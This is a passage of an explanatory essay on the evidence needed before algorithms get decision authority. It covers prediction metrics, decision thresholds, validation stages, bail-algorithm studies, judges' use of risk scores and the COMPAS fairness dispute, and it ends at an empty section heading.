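# What evidence should justify letting algorithms decide in courts, medicine and road safety

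## What does it mean to give an algorithm decision authority, and how is its performance measured?

Algorithms have informed official decisions about people for about a century. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that American criminal justice began using statistical prediction in the 1920s, and that by 2021 judges in 28 states could use algorithms in sentencing. In medicine, prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a disease, and newer cars carry software that brakes or steers when a crash is imminent. In all these settings, an algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns information about a case into a score, a category or an action. Sometimes a statistician writes the procedure; in machine learning, a computer derives it from large numbers of past cases with known outcomes.

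An algorithm has decision authority when it can settle a case, or rule out options in it, without a person having to agree. When algorithms are used, a person usually still makes the decision, but sometimes no person does.

### Four degrees of authority

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) distinguishes an algorithm's output from the consequential decision that follows it. For example, software may label a tumour malignant, and a doctor may then order further tests. An algorithm has more authority when people have less discretion over how its output leads to a decision.

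- Advice: a person decides, with the output as one consideration among others. Custody officers in Durham, England, see a forecast of whether a suspect will reoffend and then make up their own minds.
- A default that a person may override: the output takes effect unless somebody steps in, as when a court releases everyone whom a tool recommends for release unless the judge orders otherwise.
- A gate: a score alone decides whether a case may go forward to a human decision-maker, as in Louisiana, where a risk score can bar a prisoner from a parole hearing.
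- Sole decision: the output settles the matter, as with a device that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor, or a driverless taxi.

When an algorithm acts as a gate to a parole board, its score alone decides the outcome for prisoners who fail. This is easy to underrate because the human board still makes every grant of parole, and the algorithm seems only to sort cases beforehand.

The lower degrees of authority can also shift in practice. A judge who accepts every recommendation gives the tool more authority than the law did, while other judges continue to exercise their own. In 2019 New York City introduced a pre-trial tool that recommended release for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped to build it, report that judges then released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants.

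### One thousand defendants

Take 1,000 people who come before a court, 200 of whom would reoffend if released. The base rate, meaning how common the predicted event is in the group, is 20 per cent. A tool flags some of them as high risk, with these results:

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

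Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 140 of 200, or 70 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 560 of 800, or 70 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 240 of the 800 people who would not reoffend, or 30 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 140 of 380, or about 37 per cent.

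A tool can correctly classify 70 per cent of the people who will have the outcome and 70 per cent of those who won't, yet be wrong about nearly two in three of the people it flags. This happens here because the second group is four times as large as the first. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* why sensitivity and predictive value answer different questions. Sensitivity is calculated among people who have the outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. The judge or doctor has only the tool's flag, and predictive value measures how often such flags are right.

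Predictive value also depends on the base rate. For the same tool, it falls to about 11 per cent in a population where 5 per cent would reoffend. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, give an extreme example from screening newborns for a disorder that affects 1 in 250,000. Even with perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 in 13,000, a positive result would be right 4.9 per cent of the time.

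Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly, is misleading here. The tool scores 70 per cent, while a rule that flagged nobody would score 80 per cent.

Two further measures, AUC and calibration, assess the scores themselves. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The court's tool has only two outputs, so many pairs tie, and if each tie counts as half, its AUC is 0.70. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates; for example, about 30 per cent of people given a 30 per cent risk should have the event. If the tool printed "37 per cent" beside each flagged name and "10 per cent" beside the others, it would be well calibrated, because about 37 per cent of the flagged people and about 10 per cent of the unflagged people (60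 of 620) would reoffend. If the supplier confused sensitivity with predictive value and printed "70 per cent" beside the flagged names instead, sensitivity, specificity and AUC would not change, but a judge who took the figure at face value would overestimate the risk.

Real models can also rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women whose data were not used to build it. They found a high AUC of 0.91, but 23 per cent more women had cancer than the model's probabilities implied. They point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC.

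### Where to draw the line

A score turns into a decision only when somebody sets a threshold for action. Let *p* be a person's risk, C(false positive) the cost of acting when there was no need, and C(false negative) the cost of failing to act when there was. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false positive), and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C(false negative). Acting is the cheaper course when

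*p* × C(false negative) > (1 − *p*) × C(false positive),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false positive) / [C(false positive) + C(false negative)].

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. This formula relies on calibrated risk estimates, a condition stated in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022). A defendant with a true risk of 12 per cent but an estimated risk of 25 per cent would be wrongly placed above the threshold.

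Somebody has to decide how many people may be jailed needlessly to prevent one crime, or how many patients may have an unnecessary operation so that one cancer does not go untreated. Data alone cannot settle whether that number should be four, and doctors who know the same facts disagree about it. For ADNEX, a common threshold is a 10 per cent risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to 9 needless major operations for each one that a malignant tumour required. Clinicians from several countries, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, put reasonable thresholds anywhere from 5 per cent (19 needless operations for each necessary one) to 40 per cent (3 for every 2).

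Police and courts face the same choice but have less practice at stating it. The Durham forecast comes from the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, which Durham Constabulary built with Cambridge University. Senior officers helped decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before the model was built. The result was roughly two "cautious" errors, which overstate a suspect's risk, for each "dangerous" one, which understates it. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the developers called this a policy choice. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in American courts, the builders of an algorithm sometimes set the thresholds alone. That is hard to defend, because a software supplier has no special standing to decide what a month of someone's liberty is worth.

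The weight given to a missed case relative to a false alarm also determines whether a tool is worth using, even when its accuracy stays the same. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 4, the errors of the court's tool have a weighted total of 240 + (4 × 60) = 480, compared with 800 for flagging nobody and 800 for flagging everybody. If the two errors count equally, the tool's total is 300, which is worse than the 200 for flagging nobody. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the tool's total is 840, which is worse than the 800 for flagging everybody. Van Calster and colleagues want every evaluation of a medical model to include this kind of comparison with "treat all" and "treat none", and they argue that good discrimination and calibration don't establish that a model is fit for use.

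### What a clean record proves

The measures so far cover errors common enough to count. Often the failure people fear most has not happened yet, so they are tempted to treat the risk as zero.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to correct this habit among surgeons. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of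 keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

Whether such a bound is reassuring depends on the rate it is compared with. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a dye, injected by radiologists, that is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The upper bound on its reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the old dye's known rate. A new dye exactly as dangerous as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78 per cent of the time. Bringing the bound down to the old rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

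Winkler and colleagues think people should go beyond the bound. They would start from what experts already believe, for example that the new dye probably resembles the old, and update on the data. With one plausible starting point, the 95 per cent bound drops from 1.8 to 0.11 per cent. This seems right as a guide to a doctor's own choice, but it is awkward as a standard for granting authority, because almost all of the reassurance comes from assuming that the new thing resembles the old, which is usually the point in dispute.

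It also matters whether the trials are independent. Copies of one program can all fail together when their inputs change, whereas two surgeons seldom make the same mistake at the same time. After such a change, a thousand error-free trials under the old conditions provide much less evidence of the program's reliability than a thousand independent trials would.

### From old records to live use

Evidence about an algorithm usually accumulates in steps, starting with the easiest to collect. The first is retrospective accuracy, which measures how well the algorithm predicts past cases with known outcomes, ideally cases that the developers held back while building the model. Good accuracy can show that the data contain a usable pattern, but not that the pattern holds elsewhere. Some outcomes are also often missing because of past decisions. For example, the data can't show whether a suspect who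 was kept in custody would have reoffended if released. This problem is known as selective labels.

External validation tests the algorithm on people, places or times that played no part in building it. HART's developers built it from 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, and an internal check found that it classified 68.5 per cent of them correctly. On 14,882 events from 2013, it classified 62.8 per cent correctly. Sensitivity for the high-risk group, which matters most to the public, fell from 72.6 to 52.75 per cent. This was a mild test, since the new events came from the same police force only a year later. The size of the drop is a reason to be cautious about performance figures that come from the data used to build a model.

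In silent running, or shadow mode, the algorithm processes live cases while the people in charge cannot see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model from a Toronto children's hospital that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back past cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys from new patients, and it flagged every one of them. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had the condition on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, which had changed from JPEG in the original data to PNG in the new cases. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining the model reached 0.91 on a second silent run.

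The predictions harmed no child, because no doctor saw them. For the same reason, a silent, or shadow-mode, trial cannot show how doctors would use the output or whether patients would fare better. Its results can still form one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a shadow-mode trial of chest X-ray software whose results went into a safety case.

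Performance can also be measured in a randomised trial, where chance determines which cases go ahead with the algorithm and which without, and researchers compare what happens to the people. *AI as an intervention* regards clinical software in general as a treatment, with improved patient outcomes as the goal. Trials are expensive, and the rule of three shows why few are large enough to catch rare disasters. Their results are also specific to the arrangement tested. A legislature would learn very little about using a score as a gate from a trial in which judges saw the same score as advice.

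Monitoring in use comes last, when the algorithm already has decision authority. It can detect rare failures and drift, which is a change in performance because the population, setting or inputs have changed since testing. But often no untreated group remains for comparison, and monitoring depends on someone checking the results. New York City did not replace its pre-trial tool, which dated from 2003, until 2019. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the tool showed signs of miscalibration by race.

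### Who has to prove what, and against whom

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. With the same data on the dye, hospitals may switch to the new one after 167 patients if the burden is on its doubters, but they keep the old one until the record is much longer if the burden is on the new dye's supporters.

In American criminal justice, the burden of proof has tended to fall by default on those who doubt an algorithm. Suppliers know more about their algorithms than the agencies that buy them, few algorithms are properly evaluated before use, and in 2021 Ludwig and Mullainathan could find no general requirement for such an evaluation. They think well-built algorithms can beat judges, and they are right that delay does harm. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points above that of the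 strictest fifth, and each year spent waiting for better proof is another year in which release depends partly on which judge a defendant gets. That is a reason to measure an algorithm against judges, but not to use it without measuring.

The choice of comparator, meaning the person, practice or system an algorithm is judged against, can decide the result before anyone collects data. HART's 62.8 per cent accuracy looks strong beside the 41 per cent that Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate for random guessing, but less so beside the 48 per cent it would get by calling every suspect moderate risk. The comparison relevant to HART's purpose is with custody officers, and those results were not yet in when Scantamburlo and colleagues wrote in 2018, a year after the tool's launch.

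The right comparator depends on how much authority the algorithm has. An algorithm that advises officials should be compared with the same officials working without it, and one that decides alone should be compared with the practice it replaces. One that acts as a gate should be compared with the hearing that will no longer take place. This is the most demanding case, because a hearing can bring out facts that no database holds. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that judges sometimes use such facts well and sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from them. Where a person can override the score, researchers can at least study which happens more often. They can't do this when a gate prevents the hearing, and if a prisoner stays in prison because of a score, there is no outcome against which to check the score.

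## Do risk scores outperform judges, and do judges who see them decide better?

Psychologists were comparing fixed rules with expert judgement long before courts adopted today's risk scores, and the rules usually did better. In 1954 Paul Meehl contrasted two ways of predicting how patients would behave. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts of a case, while in clinical prediction a professional weighs them by training and intuition. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined the results of many later comparisons in a meta-analysis, and the formulas still had the advantage. In *Robophobia*, which argues against prejudice towards machines, the legal scholar Woods lists clinical health, psychology, hiring and admissions among the fields where algorithms have outperformed people. Desmarais et al. report the same pattern for violent and criminal behaviour, which is what courts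 need to know about.

Judges' recorded forecasts of reoffending have been weak. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, estimated how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those estimates and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who describe this study, also cite research by Berk that found substantial misprediction in parole. Judges are also influenced by things unrelated to the defendant, and sentences in Louisiana rise by about 6 per cent after Louisiana State University's football team loses a game it was expected to win.

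This evidence does not show that the particular tool a court buys will outperform its judges, because it concerns other formulas. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a review of 19 risk tools in correctional facilities that rated them "moderate at best" at prediction, and say that some tools in use were no more accurate than the judges whose errors they were supposed to correct. A tool's label can also be misleading. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, seems to rest largely on its designers' judgements rather than on machine learning.

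### An algorithm against New York's judges

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test on real bail cases. They trained an algorithm on a large set of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using gradient boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules. The algorithm used only information that judges also had at the bail hearing. It predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law made that the focus of pretrial risk assessment.

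The simulated gains were large. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, and racial disparities would have narrowed too. These are alternatives based on the same ranking of defendants, and a city would choose between them, or a point in between, by deciding how many people to release. Both figures also assume that the ranking alone decides every case, and New York has never given an algorithm that authority.

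The main difficulty with such a test is that no one knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. Estimating their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files is risky, because judges may have jailed them for reasons not in their files.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of the problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose that a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that two judges see much the same mix of defendants. Out of 1,000 defendants each, the lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 750. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the algorithm pick the 150 riskiest for detention. That leaves 750 people, the same number that the strict judge released. If 90 of them missed court, compared with 110 of the strict judge's 750, the algorithm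 chose better at the same release rate, and nobody had to guess an outcome. (The numbers here are invented to show the method.)

This method can test an algorithm that jails some of the people whom lenient judges release, but it can't show what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. Predicting the effects of jailing fewer people therefore requires more assumptions than predicting the effects of jailing the same number but choosing different people.

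Later work on the same city supports the general finding but qualifies it. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because that is a minimum, some of the other judges may make such mistakes too. Still, the estimate means that an average gain over the judges may hide a good deal of variation among them.

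### What else a judge may be trying to do

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but had another reason for the release, such as the defendant being the only carer of a small child. An algorithm that scores the decision on missed court dates alone will count it as a mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this omitted payoff bias. The algorithm's designers leave out something the decision-maker cares about, then credit the algorithm with an improvement.

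The objection is weaker before trial than at sentencing. Before trial, the law usually limits judges to considering flight risk and public safety, so a prediction covers most of what they should consider. At sentencing they must also weigh blame, remorse and what society considers a just punishment. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would address only part of that decision, so results from bail courts don't automatically apply to sentencing.

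Kleinberg and colleagues tried to answer the objection by checking other outcomes that judges might have cared about. The algorithm was designed to predict missed court dates, but it also did better than the judges on re-arrest, violent crime and racial disparity. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the judges were pursuing public safety instead. The checks can't cover aims that the data don't record, such as keeping a family together, and Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that checking several outcomes is not yet standard practice.

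### Untrained people against COMPAS

In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that people with little or no experience of criminal justice could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their average accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

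If people given five facts and a few minutes can match a commercial tool, the tool looks like poor value. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the study design had made people look more accurate than they would be in practice. The descriptions included only the most predictive facts, so little could distract participants. Participants could also learn from instant feedback, whereas a judge finds out months later, or never, what became of a defendant. About half the defendants in the sample reoffended, so participants who guessed "yes" half the time were not far off the true rate.

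Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied these conditions, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 people. On the original data, their result was nearly the same as the original. When they asked about re-arrest for violent crime, which is much rarer, the humans were less accurate than the risk score. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the last row calculated from the base rates.

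| | Any re-arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent re-arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who got feedback | 64 | 83 |
| People who got no feedback | 62 | 60 |
| COMPAS | 65 | 89 |
| Lin and colleagues' own model | 68 | 89 |
| Predicting that nobody will be re-arrested | 52 | 89 |

In the right-hand column, COMPAS did no better than a rule that clears everybody, though it far outperformed people. The column mainly shows that people overestimate rare risks, even after researchers have repeatedly told them how rare the event is. Because of this problem, Lin and colleagues turned to measures of how well predictions rank people by risk.

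The researchers also used two sets of cases scored with another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants received ten more facts about each person, including details of work, education and drinking. These facts improved the statistical model's risk ranking but barely changed the participants' ranking. In the set with the lowest reincarceration rate, 9 per cent, the half that participants considered riskiest included 58 per cent of the people who went back to prison. A random half would include 50 per cent on average. The riskiest half according to LSI-R included 74 per cent, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own model included 80 per cent.

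Dressel and Farid's result therefore holds when people read short, tidy descriptions and get instant feedback, but courts offer neither. Both experiments are evidence about how people handle lists of facts, since they tested online volunteers who never met a defendant or heard a lawyer. COMPAS performed rather poorly, because a simple regression model using the same five facts matched or beat it. Its errors also fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, which is a separate issue from its accuracy.

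### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

Better predictions help only if they change decisions. In Kentucky, judges' decisions differed widely from the recommendations that came with the risk scores. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points after the state made risk assessment mandatory if judges had followed those recommendations in every case.

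Judges did not always follow the risk scores. Megan Stevenson studied the reform in 2018 using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after a given date. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite her work as showing that decisions returned to their earlier pattern within a few years.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same reform and separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction that usually accompanies it. Kentucky's judges already received a predicted risk for each defendant. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation against money bail (money a defendant must pay to leave jail) when the predicted risk was low or moderate, but no recommendation when it was high. The predictions did not change, so judges' decisions should not have changed either if they depended only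 on the information judges received about risk.

Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change over the same period in high-risk ones, a method known as difference-in-differences. A second comparison used only cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Other things differed across that cut-off too, but they had also differed before June 2011, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. Both methods produced similar estimates. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by about half, or 10 to 15 percentage points across the low- and moderate-risk group.

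Judges had no new information about the defendants. Albright argues that the recommendations instead protected them from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that issued it, while a judge who ignored it takes the blame alone. This fits the evidence, although the effect on bail is much better established than the judges' motive.

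The legislature's choice of threshold changed judges' decisions even when they already had the underlying score, so advice may not be harmless. This also complicates the idea that Kentucky's tool had no effect. Stevenson followed the system over several years and found that it drifted back toward earlier practice, while Albright isolated one change between 2011 and 2013 and found a real effect, though well short of what full compliance would have produced. (The 37-point figure is for people released and Albright's is for decisions without money bail, so the two are only roughly comparable.) Neither figure shows that judges decided better, since that depends on whether the people freed by greater leniency mostly return to court and stay out of trouble.

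Black defendants gained less leniency from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mostly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less inclined to follow it. Stevenson had found a similar difference between places. Albright describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia as showing that judges could be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite that study as an example of tools falling short of policymakers' goals. So even a score that treats two groups identically could widen the gap between them when judges use it.

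### When judges overrule the score

Judges hear facts that no database holds, which is a reason not to expect them to follow every risk score. Only measurement can show whether their overrides improve their decisions or introduce errors.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pre-trial risk score. The judges see the score and a recommendation, and their decisions are often harsher or more lenient than recommended. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, which removes much of the worry that they are pursuing other aims.

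A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than it recommends, or because she thinks it is wrong about a particular defendant. Only the second kind of override depends on how well she predicts misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The better predictor is the one with the lower rate of misconduct among the defendants released.

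Selective labels are a problem here too, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants below a given score, they compared misconduct under judges who released different shares of them, then extended the pattern to the point where everyone would be released. The resulting estimate depends on the shape of the line they drew, but several other ways of drawing it gave similar results, as did counting only violent crime or only missed court dates.

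On average, the overrides raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random choices. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information outside the file. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk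 defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

A court cannot easily tell in advance which judges will override the algorithm well. Age, politics and years of experience don't distinguish them, and the one notable difference is that they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To let only these judges override, a court would have to track each judge's results for long enough to separate skill from luck. Barring all judges from overriding would reduce misconduct on average in this city, but it would also lose the corrections that the best judges make.

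The study compares judges who see the algorithm's score with the algorithm alone, but not with judges who don't see the score. It therefore doesn't show whether the score helps judges, who may do worse than the algorithm and still decide better with its help than without it.

### How a better score can change so little

The benefit of an accurate tool can easily fail to show up in the statistics. Suppose judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants and release 700, of whom 105 go on to miss court or commit a crime. A more accurate tool identifies 100 released people whose risk is 40 per cent and 100 jailed people whose risk is only 15 per cent. Jailing the first group and releasing the second would prevent 40 incidents and add 15, reducing the total from 105 to 80 without changing the number jailed.

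If judges accept one recommendation in five, they jail 20 people they would have released and release 20 they would have jailed. This prevents 8 incidents and causes 3, so the total falls from 105 to 100. Ordinary variation in a court's caseload could easily hide a change of that size. If judges instead accept one in five of the stricter recommendations and none of the lenient ones, incidents fall to 97, but the jail holds 320 people. The lower crime figures would look like success, but part of the drop would come from jailing more people.

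A score can also become more accurate without changing any recommendation, so a better AUC alone does not show that any case would end differently. Lin and colleagues found that ten extra facts improved their model's ranking of defendants in the LSI-R data. But hardly anyone's predicted risk rose above 50 per cent, so a yes-or-no prediction at that threshold was almost always "no", with or without the extra facts.

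A defendant's time in jail can also depend on what happens after the judge's decision. In Kentucky, defendants given money bail had to pay it before going home, so two people with the same score and the same bail could spend very different amounts of time in jail because only one had savings.

Racial disparities can persist for a similar reason, since they depend on which defendants benefit from the recommendations judges choose to follow. New York's release figures after 2019, like Albright's from Kentucky, suggest that Black defendants benefited less. A developer who tests only the tool can miss this disparity, because it arises from how judges use the score.

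### If judges already behave like formulas

Researchers have recently examined how far judges already work by rule. Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions made between 2020 and 2025 by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most were the more serious misdemeanour cases that go to a hearing. The magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5 per cent of the cases.

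For each magistrate the team fitted decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age, past warrants and the type of charge. Trees no more than five questions deep reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates, but the team had first removed every decision that none of a magistrate's well-fitting trees could reproduce, about 18 per cent of the total. Before that step, the best tree's accuracy ranged from roughly 60 to 99 per cent, depending on the magistrate.

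They removed those cases because they considered the data faulty. They read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to a form filled in wrongly, a record from another county, or a detail that came up at the hearing. The first two are defects in the data, but the third is information that the magistrate had and the data lacked. In one pair of family assaults with the same recorded features, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence had been worse. A formula using the county's data would have given both defendants the same result. Calling such decisions noise ignores the best argument for having a hearing, which is that the magistrate can learn relevant facts missing from the data.

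The differences between magistrates are more troubling. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the trees gave opposite answers for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. If the county already uses 21 unwritten formulas, there is some case for publishing a single formula and debating it openly.

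The researchers had no data on what the defendants did after release, so they can't say which magistrate's rule was best, or whether one formula would decide better than 21. A county that standardised on one rule could easily choose a bad one. The researchers don't propose replacing magistrates, because they think a person is still needed to catch wrong data and unusual circumstances, and their sample suggests that neither is rare.

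### Do people judge machines more harshly than each other?

Woods argues that algorithms should be judged by whether they outperform the current way of doing a job, but that people demand near perfection from them while tolerating dreadful results from one another. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after learning that the human was less effective. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Ludwig and Mullainathan quote, 58 per cent of American adults thought that algorithms would always be biased, and 56 per cent found it unacceptable to use them for decisions such as parole.

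He is right that a risk score should be compared with the judges it would advise. Evidence that a score makes mistakes does little to settle whether courts should use it when judges make mistakes too. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that many judges would fail a test of their accuracy, which courts have never required them to take. Anyone who objects to a score's 30 per cent false positive rate should also give an estimate of the judges' rate.

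Woods's examples from road safety are weaker because their comparisons are unreliable. After an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut down the company's programme, although human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state in 2018 and prompted no such response. Those counts don't show which is safer without the number of miles each drove. Woods does use rates for Tesla, which reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance software engaged, against one for every 492,000 miles on American roads generally. But the manufacturer supplied the count, a human was supervising, and drivers could choose when to switch the software on, so the sevenfold difference may be due as much to when and where drivers used the software as to the software itself.

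In the courts, algorithms have often been held to a lower standard than people. Officials can buy an algorithm with very little scrutiny even when opinion polls show public hostility to it. American agencies adopted risk scores with no general duty to test them first, and few people seem to have demanded perfection before buying them.

There are also decent reasons to ask for more evidence about an algorithm than about one judge. A harsh judge affects her own caseload, but the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial score used in Kentucky, New Jersey and elsewhere, covers jurisdictions with more than 66 million people, so one badly chosen weight can repeat the same error in all of them. Ludwig and Mullainathan respond that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and fix than a judge's. Their argument is persuasive for a published formula like the ones Manchanda and colleagues recommend, but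 much less so for a tool whose supplier keeps its workings secret, since neither the defendant nor the court can look for the fault.

Angelova and colleagues' method compares bail decisions made by a judge with those based on a risk score, for the same defendants and at the same release rate. A county could use it to find out which of its judges should be overruling the score. Sentencing decisions can't be tested this way, because preventing reoffending is only one purpose of a sentence, and a judge who gives a remorseful defendant a shorter term has not made a prediction that can be checked.

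## What evidence can show that an algorithm is fair?

An algorithm can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different mistakes about them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its supplier, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both had figures to support their claims because they used different definitions of fairness.

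### The dispute in Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched those people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. The false negative rate in the table is the share of true cases that the tool misses.

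| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

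Northpointe emphasised predictive value. Flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, so a judge could read the flag the same way for both. The scores were also calibrated across the two groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

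*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake distorts predictive values, so the 63 and 59 per cent in the table are probably too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds because it rests on false positive and false negative rates, which the mistake changes little.

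### Why both sides could be right

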